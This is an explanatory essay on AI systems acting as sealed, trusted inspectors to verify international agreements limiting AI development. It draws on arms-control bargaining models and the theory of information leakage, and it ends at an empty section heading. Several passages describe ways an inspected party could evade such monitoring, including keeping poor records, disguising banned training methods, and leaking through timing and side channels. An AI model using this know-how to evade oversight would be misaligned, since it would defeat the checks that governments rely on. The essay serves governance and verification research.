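# AI systems as trusted intermediaries for verifying agreements on AI development

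## What an AI intermediary is meant to do

An AI intermediary is an AI system that two parties who don't trust each other allow to see confidential material so that it can report one agreed finding. Its most ambitious use would be in agreements between states, or between rival companies, to limit the development of AI. As in nuclear arms control, a government will not hold back on a technology with military value unless it can check that its rival is holding back too, but the rival will not reveal the information needed to check.

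In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call a treaty without verification "toothless", since each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. But according to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, states are reluctant to be inspected because they fear that a rival will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies because they fear that competitors will learn the insights their lead depends on. These fears are genuine. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of arms control, finds a trade-off between transparency and security in every agreement with monitoring provisions, and the loss of security may well exceed the value of the deal. AI probably makes this trade-off harder. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised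 equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so verification would have to cover the work of scientists and computers across a whole country.

Human inspectors could verify a missile treaty because a missile is a large object that has to leave the factory. AMC Insights (2026) describes how, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The evidence that a data centre is training a forbidden model is mostly in code and records inside it, and a human inspector who reads them will still know what they contain after leaving.

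### Two states and a verdict

Suppose states A and B agree that each will declare every training run above a set size and that neither will do one banned kind of research on its declared computing clusters. Some actual proposals are stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the proposal's authors work, sets the threshold for covered clusters at the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, just high enough to exclude most household computing.

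A wants to know whether B is complying, which makes A the verifying party and B the inspected party (the "verifier" and the "prover" in technical papers). The two governments agree on the question, the material the AI inspector may read, and the answers it may give. They install the inspector in B's facility on a machine with no connection to the outside. It reads B's code and the cluster's logs of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. A filter then lets out one of three answers: "yes" if B has kept both rules, "no" if B has broken at least one, or "inconclusive" if the material doesn't settle the question. Both governments receive the answer, and the machine then erases everything it has read. On another day, the same procedure runs in A's facility with the roles reversed.

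If the inspector misses a violation, A goes on restraining itself while B does not. If it flags a party that complied, the false alarm could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping. The inconclusive verdict spares the inspector from guessing when logs are missing, but it also lets B avoid being found in violation by keeping bad records. A and B would therefore have to agree beforehand on what follows an inconclusive verdict. A yes also doesn't cover clusters that B never declared, which have to be found through satellites, chip registers and spies.

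The AI intermediary may have to keep A's test questions from B as well as B's code from A. As Harack notes, a test of what a model can tell its users about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and if B knows the test in advance, it can prepare a model that passes but still defeats the test's purpose.

All of this is verification. *AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defines this as determining whether countries' AI complies with their treaty obligations. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes it from the older computer science sense of the word, in which developers check a system they control. A does not control B's cluster, so A faces every technical difficulty of the older task and must also account for the possibility that B is dishonest.

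Enforcement is how a party responds to a verdict that another party has broken the agreement, whether by protesting, imposing sanctions, withdrawing or doing something more severe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists three purposes for verification: to detect violations, to deter them and to let parties demonstrate that they comply. Deterrence depends on enforcement, because a verdict won't deter violations if nobody acts on it. Shulman and Armstrong observe that states can punish a breach of a nuclear agreement after the fact, whereas a state that secretly achieved a runaway improvement in AI might be strong enough to withstand the punishment. If they are right, a correct verdict that arrives six months late could be of very little use.

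### The technical vocabulary

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers. The largest runs take weeks or months on thousands of chips. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, so a treaty can set a threshold in those terms. The threshold becomes outdated, however, because the computing power used for frontier training keeps growing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that it has doubled roughly every six months over a decade.

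Model weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so developers guard them closely.

A hash is a short string, typically 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. This lets B commit to a log without showing it. B joins the log to a long random number and gives A only the hash of the two together. The random number stops A from identifying the log by hashing likely guesses. Months later, B gives the inspector the log and the random number, and the inspector recomputes the hash. If the hashes match, B has not altered the log since the commitment. B could still have committed to a false log, so Harack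 proposes that the commitments come from hardware that A has reason to trust.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that shields a computation even from the machine's owner. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it loaded, which A can compare with the program both sides approved. The technology comes from commercial cloud computing. Harack thinks it is good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity but would not rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. One scheme in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) therefore adds purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

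A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. In a textbook example, B claims to have coloured a network of points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. B shuffles the three colours at random, commits to the colour of every point and lets A choose one line. B then opens the commitments for the two points at its ends. A sees two different colours but learns nothing else about the colouring, because the colours were shuffled. If B is lying, A would detect it by choosing at least one of the *m* lines, so the probability that B goes undetected through *k* rounds, each with a fresh shuffle, is at most (1 − 1/*m*)^*k*. With 30 lines and 300 rounds, that is less than 1 in 20,000.

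Secure multi-party computation lets several parties learn the result of an agreed function of their private inputs, and nothing beyond what that result implies. In Andrew Yao's founding example from 1982, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their fortunes. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which two companies want to know how many customer age ranges they have in common. Each company writes its ranges as a row of ones and zeros, and a circuit of logic gates compares the rows position by position and counts the matches. One company encrypts the circuit gate by gate, the other evaluates it in encrypted form, and they decrypt only the total.

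### Why a model that reads

Cryptography works well for A and B's declaration rule because checking whether a logged run exceeded a given number of operations requires only addition and comparison. The check can be written as a circuit, and the secrecy of the result then depends on mathematics.

Nobody knows how to write down *F* for the ban on a kind of research. The same training loop can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. Engineers can spread an experiment over several code bases, give the files dull names and describe the project in a planning memo as something else. To detect this, someone has to compare the code with the memo and the memo with the logs, with some idea of what the banned research would look like. Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, make the general point that cryptographic methods need more computation as the circuit grows,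 and that for unstructured material the circuit becomes unmanageable or cannot be specified at all. A language model can take the question in ordinary words and answer it in one run. But the parties no longer have proof that the answer is correct. They have to rely on the model being capable and trustworthy, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography.

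The paper also reports contrary evidence from a small experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged whether proposed three-colourings of a thousand random networks, each with 5 to 25 points, were valid. It was right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were valid, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. It did better at writing a program to do the check. These results are weak evidence about current models, but it seems sensible to have the AI inspector handle questions that need judgement and ordinary code do the calculations.

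A treaty could also reduce the need for judgement, e.g. by listing the training methods it permits, so that the inspector only has to check whether a run used one of them. Someone would still have to recognise when B has disguised an unlisted method as a listed one.

Human experts can read code too, and for now many of them would do it better than an AI. But people remember what they have seen, Harack argues, while software can run without retaining or transmitting anything that the job does not require, and both sides can inspect it down to the byte and prove it correct. That last claim holds for conventional programs but not for language models. A and B can confirm that the weights in the machine are the ones they agreed on, but they cannot work out how the model will judge B's code by reading billions of numbers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques inadequate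 for verifying the inner workings of frontier systems to other parties. Most disputes about the proposal arise because an AI inspector, like other software, can be made to forget what it has seen, but cannot be proved correct.

### Where the idea came from

Shulman and Armstrong suggested in 2011 that early AI systems might make AI treaties easier to verify and enforce. They had in mind systems that gave some powers a decisive advantage, which those powers could then use to impose safety rules on everyone, a cruder approach than using AI as a confidential go-between.

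The element of confidentiality came from the debate about surveillance. In a talk at a San Francisco conference in 2018, Garfinkel compared a police officer who opens a bag with one who brings a bomb-sniffing dog. An ideal dog reveals only whether the bag contains a bomb, and the rest of the contents stay private. He argued that software could stand in the same way between data and the people who would otherwise look at it, and he extended the idea to arms agreements, where monitoring can reveal details of weapons systems. Nuclear verification has a similar tool called an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a simple result. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) described an AI system that has access to raw data and follows any clue it finds, but can report only through filtered channels. He argued that even hostile states often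 gain from revealing selected facts to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they allowed surveillance flights and visits to missile sites on restricted terms.

In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues proposed that a capable model under strict limits on input, output and memory can act as the trusted third party that cryptographers usually have to do without. Two months later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues applied the idea to rival AI programmes in a single paragraph headed "AI-Assisted Inspections". An AI on the site would analyse code and commands and issue a confidentiality-preserving report or a "simple compliance verdict", which might reveal "nothing beyond whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models". They consider humans less suited to the role because they may pick up or leak information unintentionally. The paragraph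 describes the approach as "speculative but increasingly plausible" and includes no protocol or test.

They expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. The AI inspector would support the existing threat of sabotage by helping a state tell a dangerous project from a harmless commercial service before it attacks. Inspections might also keep working if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power and no longer sits in a few large data centres.

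### Inspecting, auditing and negotiating

Writers on the subject often conflate jobs that place different demands on the AI, such as inspection and auditing. An AI inspector looks for violations that the inspected party may be trying to hide, while an AI auditor checks a claim that a developer has chosen to make and wants others to believe. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a business that promises to store no passwords unencrypted. The regulator and the business agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the code with access to the database. It may report only whether it has found mishandled data. The business chose the promise and gains from a clean result, though it too has a motive to hide a bad one. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, an essay on near-term tools for cooperation, describes a looser arrangement in which two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor.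 The auditor reviews one side's data, asks for whatever seems to be missing and writes a report for both, after which its operators delete the data. Such a report gives far more information than a yes or no, but carries a greater risk of leaking secrets.

An AI intermediary could also help earlier, while A and B are still negotiating what to check. They have to agree on the size at which a run must be declared, the logs that the inspector may open and the wording of the ban. Negotiating any of these terms can reveal secrets. If B asks to exempt one cluster, A has reason to suspect that cluster. The same essay outlines AI delegates that negotiate for their principals through a neutral system and return with a proposal. The secrets in these negotiations concern what each side would accept rather than what it has done. No log or hash can show whether B has told the mediator its true limits,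 and B may get a better deal by overstating them.

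## Bargaining models: when hidden information prevents an agreement

Two perfectly rational governments can fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer to no agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100 and a war would cost each $20. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

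Rational leaders with the same information should not disagree that much about the odds. Fearon therefore traces the disagreement to private information, such as the true quality of an army or a government's willingness to bear losses. Both sides could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but each has a motive to misrepresent what it knows to get a better deal. Suppose A decides how much to demand after B announces how hard it would fight. Whatever its real resolve, B does best to make the announcement that leads to the smallest demand. A knows this, so it ignores the announcement. To convince A, B has to do something that a less determined state would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, which creates a real risk of war.

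Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An intermediary that both sides trusted could in principle have examined the Japanese army and told the Tsar only that his estimate was too optimistic. Even that might have weakened Japan's position, since Russia could have responded by sending more troops.

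Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even without hidden information. Suppose that whichever state attacks first wins 80% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 0.8 × $100 − $20 = $60 to either side, and no division of $100 gives both sides $60. Both would do better to split the money evenly than to mobilise and fight on equal terms, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise is often this large. He thinks a more common case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because a rising state cannot commit to not exploiting its future strength.

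Scholars disagree about how much each mechanism explains. Powell (2006) argues that commitment problems may explain what theories of private information do not. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. An AI intermediary can reduce hidden information directly, but it helps with a commitment problem only to the extent that the ability to detect breaches makes promises easier to keep.

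### When inspection exposes too much

An arms race is wasteful in the same way as a war, so it is puzzling that states so rarely agree to avoid one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

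In their model, A offers B a generous settlement in return for not arming. In each period B can keep the deal or secretly invest in weapons. A deal that deters B from secret cheating has to satisfy

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. S is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding conflict, which is the most A can offer as a reward and later withdraw. A withdraws the reward if B's investment succeeds, which happens with probability λ and is obvious to everyone, or if the investment fails but monitoring detects it, which happens with probability τ. The right side is what B expects to gain. W is the value of conflict to B once it has the new weapons, V is what B gets if A punishes it, and k is the cost of the investment. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

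As an invented example, suppose S is 20, W − V is 100, k is 1 and there is no discounting. Monitoring then has to detect at least 39% of failed attempts if a period of secret work succeeds 10% of the time, and at least 94% if it succeeds 20% of the time. A technology in which secret work can succeed quickly therefore needs much better monitoring, and AI may well be such a technology.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. It conflicts with a security requirement, because the more B reveals, the more A could gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Beyond some level of transparency, A would rather do that than keep the deal. A can't credibly promise otherwise, so B refuses to reveal that much. A deal is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter B from cheating stays below that level.

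The history they examine fits this account fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would reveal weaknesses. France insisted on inspections, since it had no other way to be sure that Germany remained militarily inferior. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity looks like permitted ones and takes place next to other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies this problem for technologies with both civilian and military uses. An article in War on the Rocks applies the two theories to AI and places a large training cluster between a missile silo and a biotechnology plant. The cluster is big and hard to hide, like a silo, but it can serve a commercial product one week and a military programme the next, just as a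 fermenter can make beer or biological weapons. Its records would also show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. This is probably the best theoretical argument for an AI intermediary, because A cannot exploit information that never leaves the machine. War on the Rocks calls this property of monitoring "filterability" and describes it as a conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing could achieve it against a hostile state.

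Three of the model's assumptions also fit AI badly. Monitoring in the model can miss a violation but never flags a party that complied, whereas an AI inspector would make both kinds of error. The model assumes B arms in small steps, which gives A time to react. It also treats arming as pure waste, so a deal to stop it always leaves a surplus to share. But AI development produces valuable products as well as strategic power, so an agreement to limit it could leave the parties worse off than the race would.

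### How sure A has to be before it signs

A simple calculation separates the benefit of catching a cheat from the cost of being inspected. Suppose A gains 10 if both sides keep the agreement and loses 40 if B cheats unseen. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will comply. Without inspection, A should sign only if

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) ≥ 0

which gives 50*p* ≥ 40, or *p* ≥ 0.8.

Now suppose inspection catches cheating 90% of the time, and A then reacts early enough to lose only 5. A's expected loss if B cheats is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5. The condition becomes 10*p* − 8.5(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, so 18.5*p* ≥ 8.5 and *p* ≥ 0.46. A could sign an agreement with a state it thinks is slightly more likely to cheat than to comply.

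But B will want to inspect A as well. If this costs A an amount *c* in exposed secrets whether or not B complies, the condition is

10*p* − 8.5(1 − *p*) − *c* ≥ 0, so *p* ≥ (8.5 + *c*)/18.5

At a cost of 3, the threshold rises to 11.5/18.5, or about 0.62. At a cost of 12, it rises to 20.5/18.5, or about 1.11, which is higher than any probability can be. Even if A were certain that B would comply, it would gain 10 from the agreement and lose 12 from the inspection. At any cost above 6.3, the inspection does more harm than good, because A needs more confidence in B than the 0.8 it would need without an inspection.

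An intermediary that leaks little can therefore be worth having even if it misses many violations. Suppose human experts would catch 90% of violations but reduce A's payoff by 12, while an AI inspector would catch only 50% but reduce it by 1. With the AI inspector, A's expected loss if B cheats is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5, and the threshold for signing is 23.5/32.5, or about 0.72. A would never sign with the human experts, but with the AI inspector it needs somewhat less confidence than with no inspection.

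False alarms raise the threshold. Suppose the inspector catches 90% of violations at a cost of 3, but also ends one in ten of the agreements B is keeping by wrongly flagging B. A's average gain from B's compliance then falls from 10 to 9, and the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.66. The calculation also assumes that B's honesty is fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B chooses whether to cheat, so better detection both gives A more reason to expect compliance and lowers the confidence A needs.

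### What a mediator can add

The calculation assumes that A and B have already agreed on terms. While they are still negotiating, each has a motive to misstate what it would accept, and according to economic theory, there is a limit to how much any mediator can help. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. They proved that if the ranges of possible valuations overlap, participation is voluntary and no outsider subsidises the trade, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

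Suppose A would pay B to pause a project. The pause costs B between 0 and 100 and is worth between 0 and 100 to A, with every value equally likely. The procedure with the largest average total gain produces a deal only when the pause is worth at least 25 more to A than it costs B, so about 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides fail. No procedure can do better, even one run by a perfectly honest and discreet AI mediator, unless it breaks one of the assumptions, for instance by checking the valuations instead of relying on what the parties report. B's accounts might show what a pause would cost, but there may be no record of how much political damage its leaders would accept.

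The prospects are better when the secret is each side's strength. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two players who dispute a prize. Each privately knows whether it is strong or weak, and a strong player would rather fight a weak one than accept an equal split. A mediator hears each side's claim about its strength in confidence and proposes a division, which either side can reject by going to war.

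Let the prize be worth 100, and let war reduce it to 80. Evenly matched players get 40 each from fighting, while a strong player gets 60 against a weak one, which gets 20. Each is strong with probability 0.4. Always proposing an equal split won't work, because a strong player expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 from fighting. With these numbers, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following best plan:

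- If both players say they are weak, the mediator proposes 50 each.
- If only one says it is strong, the mediator proposes 60 for that player and 40 for the other three times out of four, and otherwise 50 each.
- If both say they are strong, the mediator proposes 50 each with probability 3/8 and otherwise walks away, and war follows.

A strong player who is offered 50 can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The two are equally likely, so it expects 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 from fighting and has no reason to refuse. The risk that the mediator walks away stops weak players from claiming to be strong. The probability of war is 10% with the mediator, compared with about 13% if the players announce their strength directly to each other in the simple form of talks that Hörner and colleagues analyse. They also find that a mediator who can only recommend does as well as an arbitrator who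 can enforce decisions.

This requires several conditions, some of which an AI intermediary would meet more easily than others. The mediator has to keep secrets, which is the purpose of the sealed machine and the erasure afterwards. It has to choose between proposals in exact proportions, which ordinary code can do. It has to be unbiased, which neither side can yet confirm by inspecting a language model. It must also be able to commit to walking away, because otherwise mediation may be no better than direct talks. A diplomat who thinks peace is close will be tempted to try once more, whereas software can follow a fixed rule. But the commitment does not hold if the two governments can restart the program after it quits.

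Whether mediation helps also depends on what the parties are hiding. Hörner and colleagues report that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in confidential mediation when each side is hiding its own cost of fighting rather than its chance of winning. In AI negotiations, how close a rival is to a breakthrough resembles the chance of winning because it affects both sides' prospects, so mediation may help when that is the secret. It may not help when a side is hiding the domestic cost of a pause, which is more like the cost of fighting.

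The mediator in the model has to take each player's word, whereas an AI intermediary might be able to check it. If the AI could verify strength in the example above, it would propose 60 and 40 to unequal players and 50 each to equal ones. Nobody would gain by refusing, and the probability of war would fall from 10% to zero. In this example, checking claims is worth more than handling them discreetly. But a weak player's expected share would fall from 47 to 46, so it would prefer the mediator who can't check.

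### Disclosure on condition

Some theorists do without the third party. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which two players both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, an unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help because the other player can exploit it. A promise can work if each player binds itself to cooperate on the condition that the other has bound itself on the same terms. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to private information. Each player can bind itself to reveal what it knows depending on how the other has bound itself, so neither has to go first. The paper proves a folk theorem, a result showing which outcomes self-interested players can sustain. The theorem gives conditions under which the players reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved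 for one side without hurting the other, even judged after all the private information is known.

DiGiovanni and Clifton consider computer agents that are transparent to each other, and they show how programs could carry out the scheme. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. Governments aren't transparent to each other in this way. They could send AI delegates to negotiate, but a delegate built on a language model isn't transparent in the required sense either, because reading its weights doesn't show what it will do.

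A cruder version does not need such insight. A and B could each place a file in a sealed machine whose short, readable program releases both files or neither. A second program, perhaps an AI inspector, would have to check that the files were genuine. This settles who discloses first, but each side would still get the other's secrets, which the states in Coe and Vaynman's model fear. An AI intermediary that released only a verdict would avoid this, though the parties would again depend on a third party's judgement.

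### Intentions, promises and refusals

An intermediary can establish what B has done, and perhaps what B's files show it is planning, but not what B's leaders will want next year, which B itself may not know. Coe and Vaynman argue that A doesn't need to know this. If monitoring would reveal cheating soon enough for A to withdraw its concessions, B has a reason to comply whatever its intentions. This solves some commitment problems that seem unsolvable when neither side can observe the other.

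The reply depends on A still being able to respond. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't protect them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. If a secret AI breakthrough would give B a permanent and decisive advantage, an intermediary would help only if it detected the work while A still had time to react. The intermediary also wouldn't stop B from openly leaving the agreement when leaving became to its advantage.

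A party may also prefer that nobody knows the truth. War on the Rocks notes that a state which expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that in arms control generally, both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one.

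If inspection were accurate and had no drawbacks, every compliant party would accept it, so others could infer a violation from a refusal. Disclosure is less straightforward when the informed side would rather keep the other side in the dark, for example because the other side would use full knowledge to leave it with only the minimum it would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses such settings. Its model has many possible outcomes, and in some of them the informed side is worse off than if it had no way of disclosing evidence. Being able to prove something can therefore hurt a party, which gives it a reason to resist the creation of an inspector.

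Iraq shows how dangerous it can be to infer that a state is cheating because it refuses inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. The lack of direct evidence didn't reassure them because Iraq had successfully hidden its work in the past. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

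How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how often compliant states refuse. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B complies, and that a violator would always refuse inspection. If half of all compliant states would also refuse, to protect unrelated secrets, a refusal lowers the probability that B complies only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. If an AI inspector protected secrets so well that only one compliant state in twenty refused, the same refusal would lower it to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.2), or 17%. A trustworthy intermediary would thus make refusal much stronger evidence of a violation. But B could also refuse because it doubted the intermediary itself, and unless A knew how reasonable that doubt was, it could wrongly conclude that B was hiding a violation, as the United States did with Iraq.

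## Information theory: how much a verdict gives away

An AI intermediary can reduce but not eliminate what B reveals in an inspection, because a correct verdict depends on the secret material. Shumailov and colleagues call a computation private if no party learns anything about another party's data. No useful inspection meets this standard if it is taken literally, since A at least learns whether B complied. Ordinary programs have the same problem. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives the example of a password checker, which has to reject a wrong password and so reveals that the password is something else.

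A program that always gives the same output for the same input sorts all possible secrets into groups, one for each output. Someone who sees the output learns which group the secret belongs to and nothing else. An output with *k* possible values therefore carries, on average, at most log₂(*k*) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A verdict of yes, no or inconclusive carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) relies on this limit for tests whose questions A has to hide from B. B can still confirm that the test outputs only a pass or a fail, which leaves little room for extracting anything else.

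The number of bits leaked doesn't measure the harm done, though. If the secret is whether B has abandoned a weapons project, one bit reveals all of it. An average can also hide a rare but serious leak. Smith compares two programs that handle a secret number, here 64 bits long. One publishes the entire number if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise publishes nothing useful. The other always publishes the last nine bits. The first program gives away the whole number one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 bits to guess. Yet the first looks slightly safer by its average leak, which is about 8.2 bits compared with 9 for the second.

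Smith proposes measuring the probability that an adversary guesses the secret in one try. A verdict with *k* values can multiply that probability by at most *k*, averaged over the possible verdicts. If a verdict with three values triples the chance of guessing an encryption key, the key remains safe. But if A knows that B's project is at one of four sites, the same kind of verdict could raise A's chance of naming the right site from 25% to as much as 75%.

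### How answers add up

Shumailov and colleagues give a language model the millionaires' problem with two fortunes expressed as 32-bit whole numbers, and allow it to answer only "first" or "second". One comparison reveals little, but a millionaire who can repeat it, entering a false fortune each time, can halve the remaining range with every answer and find the other's exact fortune in 32 rounds.

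A could narrow down B's training budget in the same way. Suppose A knows only that the budget is below $10.24 billion. A asks whether B spent more than $5.12 billion and, if the answer is no, whether B spent more than $2.56 billion. Ten such answers place the budget in one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 intervals, each $10 million wide. A treaty could produce this sequence unintentionally if the parties annually revise the threshold for declaring a run, because each revision gives A a new comparison.

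The search works because A chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* shows how to compute the best sequence by working backwards from the last question. If A had to name its ten thresholds in advance, they would divide the range into only eleven intervals, each about $930 million wide if evenly spaced. But fixing the questions in advance doesn't limit what A learns if A can ask about more than thresholds. A could number the 1,024 intervals in binary and ask whether each of the ten digits in the correct interval's number is a one, which would reveal as much as the adaptive search.

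Totals that each seem harmless can also reveal individual facts when combined. An example in Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* has four unknowns, each zero or one, which could represent whether each of four sites, W, X, Y and Z, does military work. A learns that exactly one of W, X and Y does, exactly one of Y and Z, and exactly one of X and Z. If Z did not, then X and Y both would, which contradicts the first total. So Z does military work, X and Y don't, and W does.

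Adding random errors to the totals helps only if the errors are large. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, modelled a database as a string of *n* zeros and ones and let an attacker ask for the approximate sum of any subset. They proved that the attacker can efficiently reconstruct almost the whole string unless the errors are of the order of √*n*. With 400 sites, that means errors of around 20. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the general rule from a textbook by Dwork and Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

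### Refusals

An inspector that remembers its past answers and refuses any question whose answer would reveal too much can still leak information through its refusals. Shmatikov shows this by drawing on an example by Kobbi Nissim. Suppose B has three clusters, and A may learn facts about them as a group but not the size of any one. A asks for the total and gets 15. It then asks for the size of the largest, and the inspector refuses. An answer would reveal the size of a particular cluster only if all three were the same size. If the largest were 7, for example, A wouldn't know which cluster it was. A can therefore conclude from the refusal that each cluster has a size of 5.

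Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution in 2005 called simulatable auditing. The inspector decides whether to refuse by looking only at the new question and the earlier questions and answers, never at the data. Since A has the same information, it could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. But the inspector has to refuse whenever any data consistent with the earlier answers would make a reply unsafe. After reporting a total of 15, it would always refuse to give the largest size, even though the answer would nearly always be harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* offers a later method for mixed questions about sums, maxima, minima and deviations.

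An inconclusive verdict can leak information in the same way. If the AI inspector returns it whenever a definite answer would expose something sensitive, A can infer that B has something sensitive there. To avoid this, the parties could agree, before the inspector reads any of B's files, which questions are too revealing, and reserve "inconclusive" for missing or contradictory evidence. A would still learn that B's records are poor, but it probably has a right to know that.

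### Timing, wording and written reports

A one-word verdict can carry far more than 1.6 bits if A can see when it arrives. If the verdict can come at any second within an hour, the timing alone can carry up to log₂(3,600), or about 11.8 bits. Some of this leakage is accidental, as when the inspector takes longer to check a larger code base. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can also learn from a machine's power use and electromagnetic emissions, and they expect an AI intermediary to be vulnerable in these ways.

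In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, in which the owner of a data centre smuggles out the results of undeclared work. Taps on every outgoing wire hash the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. But a hash fixes only the content of a message, so the owner could still leak information through the timing of messages, the analogue properties of the signal or patterns hidden in the headers. Their design therefore includes a gateway that removes these channels. They have not built it, but they estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

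Information also flows from A to B. If A asks whether a particular cluster ran a forty-day job in March, B learns that A suspects such a job and may start looking for an informant. Even the choice of site can expose a source if the inspection comes a week after an engineer reported something. A could hide its real questions among random ones, but this uses up inspections. The way the inspector searches the files can also reveal the question. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, avoid this by having the model read every record, whatever the question, and take notes on the relevant ones. Someone who watches which records the model opens learns nothing about the question, but the model has to read the entire database each time.

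A written report is the hardest output to limit. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a page of 3,000 letters carries about 3,000 bits, nearly two thousand times as much as a three-valued verdict. Duddu and He point out that running a model in protected hardware doesn't stop it from including secrets in its answers, word for word or in paraphrase. They train the model not to repeat secrets and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious passages. But they define confidentiality as keeping sensitive inputs out of the output, a weaker standard than Smith's. A report could omit every sensitive name and number and still contain enough detail for an expert to infer them. Laboratory tests can measure how often language models leak secrets in practice.

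### Differential privacy

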